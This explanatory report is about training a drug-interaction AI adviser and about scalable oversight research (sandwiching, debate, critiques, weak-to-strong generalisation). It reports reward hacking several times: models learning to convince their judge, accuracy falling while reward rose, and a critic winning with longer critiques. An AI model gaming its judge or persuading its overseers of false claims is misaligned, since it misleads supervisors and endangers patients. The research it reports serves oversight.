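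| The developer has a way to judge answers that no single specialist can check | The model learns to convince its judge |

Researchers have tested most of these one at a time, usually on small models. No study described here combines them all, so any complete design is partly conjecture.

### A design for drug interactions

Drug interactions make a good worked example because some are in every textbook, some appear in only one case report, and most drug combinations have never been studied.

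The developer starts with the most capable base model available and trains it further on drug labels, pharmacology papers, case reports and interaction databases, holding back everything published in the last six months for later tests. The training text states each fact in several ways and in both directions, such as "clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels" and "simvastatin levels rise with clarithromycin", because Calderon and colleagues found that models often failed to recall a stored fact when the question reversed its order. Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. It might also preserve the model's knowledge of older drugs, but this is conjecture.

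The next step is to find out what the model knows. For a pair of drugs, it is better to ask how the interaction works and how large the effect is than to ask yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. A model that knows nothing about the drugs and guesses independently on four yes-or-no questions gets all four right about 6% of the time. If it guesses once from the drugs' names and sticks to that guess, it gets all four right half the time. Mixing in questions about invented drugs helps catch bluffing. Recall Rewrite provides evidence, though only from small models and everyday subjects, that developers can usefully sort claims by whether the model knows them.

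A clinical pharmacologist, a hospital pharmacist and a doctor who prescribes one of the drugs then label each pair separately. Each records a verdict, its source, how sure they are and any payments they have received from drug companies. When they disagree, the developer keeps all three verdicts instead of averaging them.

To measure the error rate, a separate team re-examines 400 randomly chosen labels with the papers open and no time limit. If it finds 20 errors, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The sample has to be random because checking only the labels that differ from the model's answers would miss every wrong label that matches them. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam show why labels need checking, but the idea that three professions make different enough mistakes is an assumption.

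The next step is supervised fine-tuning on answers that contain only claims the model can recall or that appear in its context. Some examples should involve a user who wants false reassurance, such as a man on warfarin who has already taken ibuprofen and asks the model to tell him it's fine. The answer in the training data says that it may not be fine, describes the signs of bleeding and tells him whom to call.

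Reinforcement learning then uses a scoring rule that penalises misplaced confidence when a question has a settled answer, and specialists' rubrics when it doesn't. Damani and colleagues' results support the scoring rule, and research on emergent misalignment supports choosing training examples for the motives they imply. Nobody knows how well these parts work together. For instance, a rubric that gives points for naming a mechanism encourages the model to name one even when its confidence is low, which may work against the scoring rule.

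### Search and cited sources

Search gives the model facts it never learned or can't recall. In *FLAME*, biographies written with search were more accurate, but training the model on them didn't help it write without search. The developer should therefore leave the search tool on during training, so that the model learns to use what it finds. Otherwise, a model that has learned to say "I don't know" about new drugs might still say so after its search has returned the drug's label.

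Citations also let the reader check an answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered questions about long stories with a model's help. One participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer and then look it up in the story. Software can check that a source exists and contains the quoted words, but a specialist still has to check, for a sample of answers, whether the passage supports the advice and applies to the patient's dose.

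A search that finds nothing needs careful wording. Suppose 10% of drug pairs are dangerous, and a database lists 80% of the dangerous pairs and no harmless ones. The probability that an unlisted pair is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If one of the drugs is new and the database lists only 20% of its dangerous pairs, the probability that this unlisted pair is dangerous is 8.2%. In both cases, "I found no reported interaction" is true but doesn't justify the claim that the drugs are safe together.

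### Judging answers that specialists cannot check

Suppose a patient with failing kidneys takes seven drugs, and the model recommends stopping one. A pharmacist can look up how each of the 21 pairs of drugs interacts, but she may have no way to tell whether the recommendation as a whole is right. If the developer rewards the model for whatever she approves, it may learn to persuade her rather than to give good advice. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may know more than their supervisors.

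In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to study this before models surpass every expert. In "sandwiching", researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-level answers from the model without help from the experts, who only grade the results. Her example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to answer like a random internet user. For drug interactions, nurses could supervise the model and clinical pharmacologists could grade its answers.

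A commenter on Cotra's post was sceptical because people have faced this problem for centuries. A business owner who knows no law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and the contract usually comes out worse than if the owner had known the law. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies a similar case, in which users can't fully specify or check the software they want.

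Bowman and colleagues ran the first well-known sandwiching experiment, with a 52-billion-parameter chat model. One task used MMLU exam questions, and the other used questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a five-minute limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, basic prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
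| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, but they were overconfident. On the exam questions where the weighted vote's confidence was highest, at 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Each task had only four participants, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, feedback that a supervisor wouldn't get when the answer is unknown.

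The gain on exam questions may not have required anyone to catch the model's mistakes. People who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest would be expected to score 57.2% on four-option questions. If they had answered what they knew and copied the basic model's answers to the rest, they would have scored about 76%, close to their actual 75.4%, assuming the model was as accurate on those questions as on the others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected something similar after reanalysing the data, because participants who had longer conversations with the model did worse on exam questions. This strategy stops producing a gain when the model can correctly answer every question its supervisor can.

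Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told people that the model was usually but not always right, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people improved from about 55% to 71% accuracy after talking to the model, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. Reading these arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did on questions the model got wrong. In the second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of the model's answers online. Those given a list of research questions from the model were right 73% of the time, and the rest were right 74% of the time. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

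These experiments used old models, but the problem may get worse as models become more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if people had little confidence in their own view. Models were less persuasive when arguing for false claims to people who were already confident of the truth. A pharmacist is therefore most easily misled on the questions where she most needs help, and it seems sensible for her to record her own judgement before she sees the model's.

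### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. Early experiments gave mixed results, and debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't.

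In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser who disagreed with their initial belief lowered it from 62.8% to 58.7%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models as judges. Every question had two options, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each in three short turns. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

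| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Debate clearly helped people, but they began below chance and still got over 40% of the answers wrong. Labels like these would be too inaccurate for training a drug adviser. The results for model judges ranged from a significant gain for GPT-5.2 to a large loss for Gemma, a small open model. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The model judges' results matter because reinforcement learning requires far more judgements than specialists can make, so a model usually has to do most of the judging.

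Voting also worked better than discussion. When people discussed a debate afterwards, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Requiring panels of identical models to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly because judges in the minority switched to the majority's verdict whether or not it was right. This supports having the three drug specialists give their verdicts separately.

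### Model-written critiques

A simpler method is to have a second model point out what is wrong with an answer. Earlier studies found that such critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code, though the second model sometimes reports flaws that don't exist.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when critiques help a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

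The critic made no difference with the other two pairs. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test for both problems before relying on a critic. In the drug example, "the cited trial excluded patients with kidney disease" is a more useful objection than "this answer seems overconfident" because the pharmacist can check it by opening the trial.

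Current models are unreliable critics of expert work. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared pairs of machine learning research proposals that were identical except for a flaw planted in one of them. The models often failed to pick the sound proposal, and they favoured specific detail and conventional methods even when these contained the flaw. A model asked to criticise drug advice might similarly favour a precise dose even if it is wrong.

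Training demands more of a judge than a single test does, because the model can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The same model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, for example, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

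Without a critic, the judge soon became worse at recognising wrong solutions, and the model's accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge's performance and the model's accuracy stayed stable for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when training used the answer key instead of a judge.

The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because someone training a drug adviser often has no answer key to show when accuracy has started to fall. The method also needed careful adjustment. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing longer ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

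### Learning more than the labels teach

Weak-to-strong generalisation takes a different approach. It accepts that the labels contain errors and relies on a capable model to learn the intended task anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by having a small model label examples and training a much larger one on those labels. They measured success as

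(student's accuracy − weak labeller's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak labeller's accuracy)

If a labeller is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, then the student trained on the labeller's labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches with correct labels. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to judging an adviser.

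Later work has mostly added conditions to these results. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concluded that the labeller must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels teaches the student the labeller's errors.

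Burns and colleagues also point out that supervision may be harder in practice than in their experiment. GPT-4 had probably learned little about the mistakes small models make, but a model trained on human text has learned a lot about people's. It may therefore copy a pharmacist's mistakes more easily, as the human simulator in the diamond example copies a person's.

For the patient on seven drugs, a cautious procedure would combine several of these methods. The model would break its recommendation into claims that different specialists can check, such as whether one drug blocks an enzyme, whether that enzyme clears another drug, and how failing kidneys change the dose. A critic would then name the weakest claim and cite a source, and the specialists would vote separately. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers some support for this approach, because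 it evaluates models on tasks beyond any single specialist by combining weak signals from people with narrow expertise.

One false claim can make the whole recommendation wrong, and the recommendation may be wrong even if every claim is true. Before relying on the procedure, the developer should test it in a sandwiching experiment, in which general pharmacists use it and a panel with more time and expertise grades the results.

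### An acceptance test

The finished model should pass a separate test for each of the five situations in the opening table. The thresholds here are illustrative, and a hospital might set stricter ones for blood thinners than for skin creams.

| Who knows | Test questions | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Both expert and model | 300 well-documented interactions, in varied wording | No dangerous answers, and needless refusals on at most 3% |
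| Only the expert | 300 interactions published after the training text ends | With search off, admits the gap at least 95% of the time. With search on, finds and correctly cites at least 90% |
| Only the model | 100 findings that the specialists had missed and a separate team has confirmed | Gives the finding and its source at least 90% of the time, and doesn't drop it just because a doctor disagrees |
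| Neither | 300 combinations that nobody has studied | Says that evidence is lacking at least 95% of the time, and never calls the combination safe |
| Experts share a false belief | 50 cases where the standard advice later proved wrong, and 50 where it survived a serious challenge | Reports the consensus as a consensus, describes the evidence against it, and doubts it more in the first 50 cases than in the second |

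If the model gives no dangerous answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions.

The last situation is the hardest to test. A current model's training data already says that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, so the model can give the right answer from memory when asked about 1975. The developer needs either a copy trained only on older text or reversals too recent to be in the model's training data, and few such reversals exist. The 50 cases where the advice survived are also essential because, without them, a model could pass by expressing doubt about every consensus.

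A model should have to pass every part of the test, because an average can hide a complete failure on one part. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 950 are well documented and 50 come from the other four situations. One model answers all 950 correctly but makes up answers to the other 50. Another makes 50 harmless mistakes on the well-documented questions and handles the rest correctly. Both score 95%, but only the first would make up an answer about a new drug.

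Carro and colleagues found that debate can have opposite effects that partly cancel out in the average. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief before judging debates. Debate strengthened the judge's existing belief, so accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%.

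### Should developers train on outcomes instead?

Simulating an expert may be the wrong target, because a patient needs correct advice and an expert's opinion is only a stand-in for it. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from wins and losses and probably makes good moves that top players wouldn't recognise as good. Expert raters would have marked some of those moves as mistakes. Kenton and colleagues' results also support this view, since training on the answer key beat training on a judge's verdicts, even when the judge had a critic. They say that a developer would simply use the answer key if one were available.

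This is a good argument wherever a quick and reliable check exists. A laboratory can measure whether one drug slows the breakdown of another, and a developer should train on that measurement instead of a pharmacologist's guess. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new problems was larger with the answer key than with a model as judge.

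Many of the answers experts give can't be checked quickly. If a combination of drugs raises the yearly risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 2%, a trial would need to follow roughly 2,300 patients in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Hospital records are quicker to use, but doctors tend to avoid risky combinations in frail patients, so the records can make a dangerous combination look safe. Whether the warfarin patient who has fallen twice should stay on the drug depends partly on what he values, so no outcome can settle that question.
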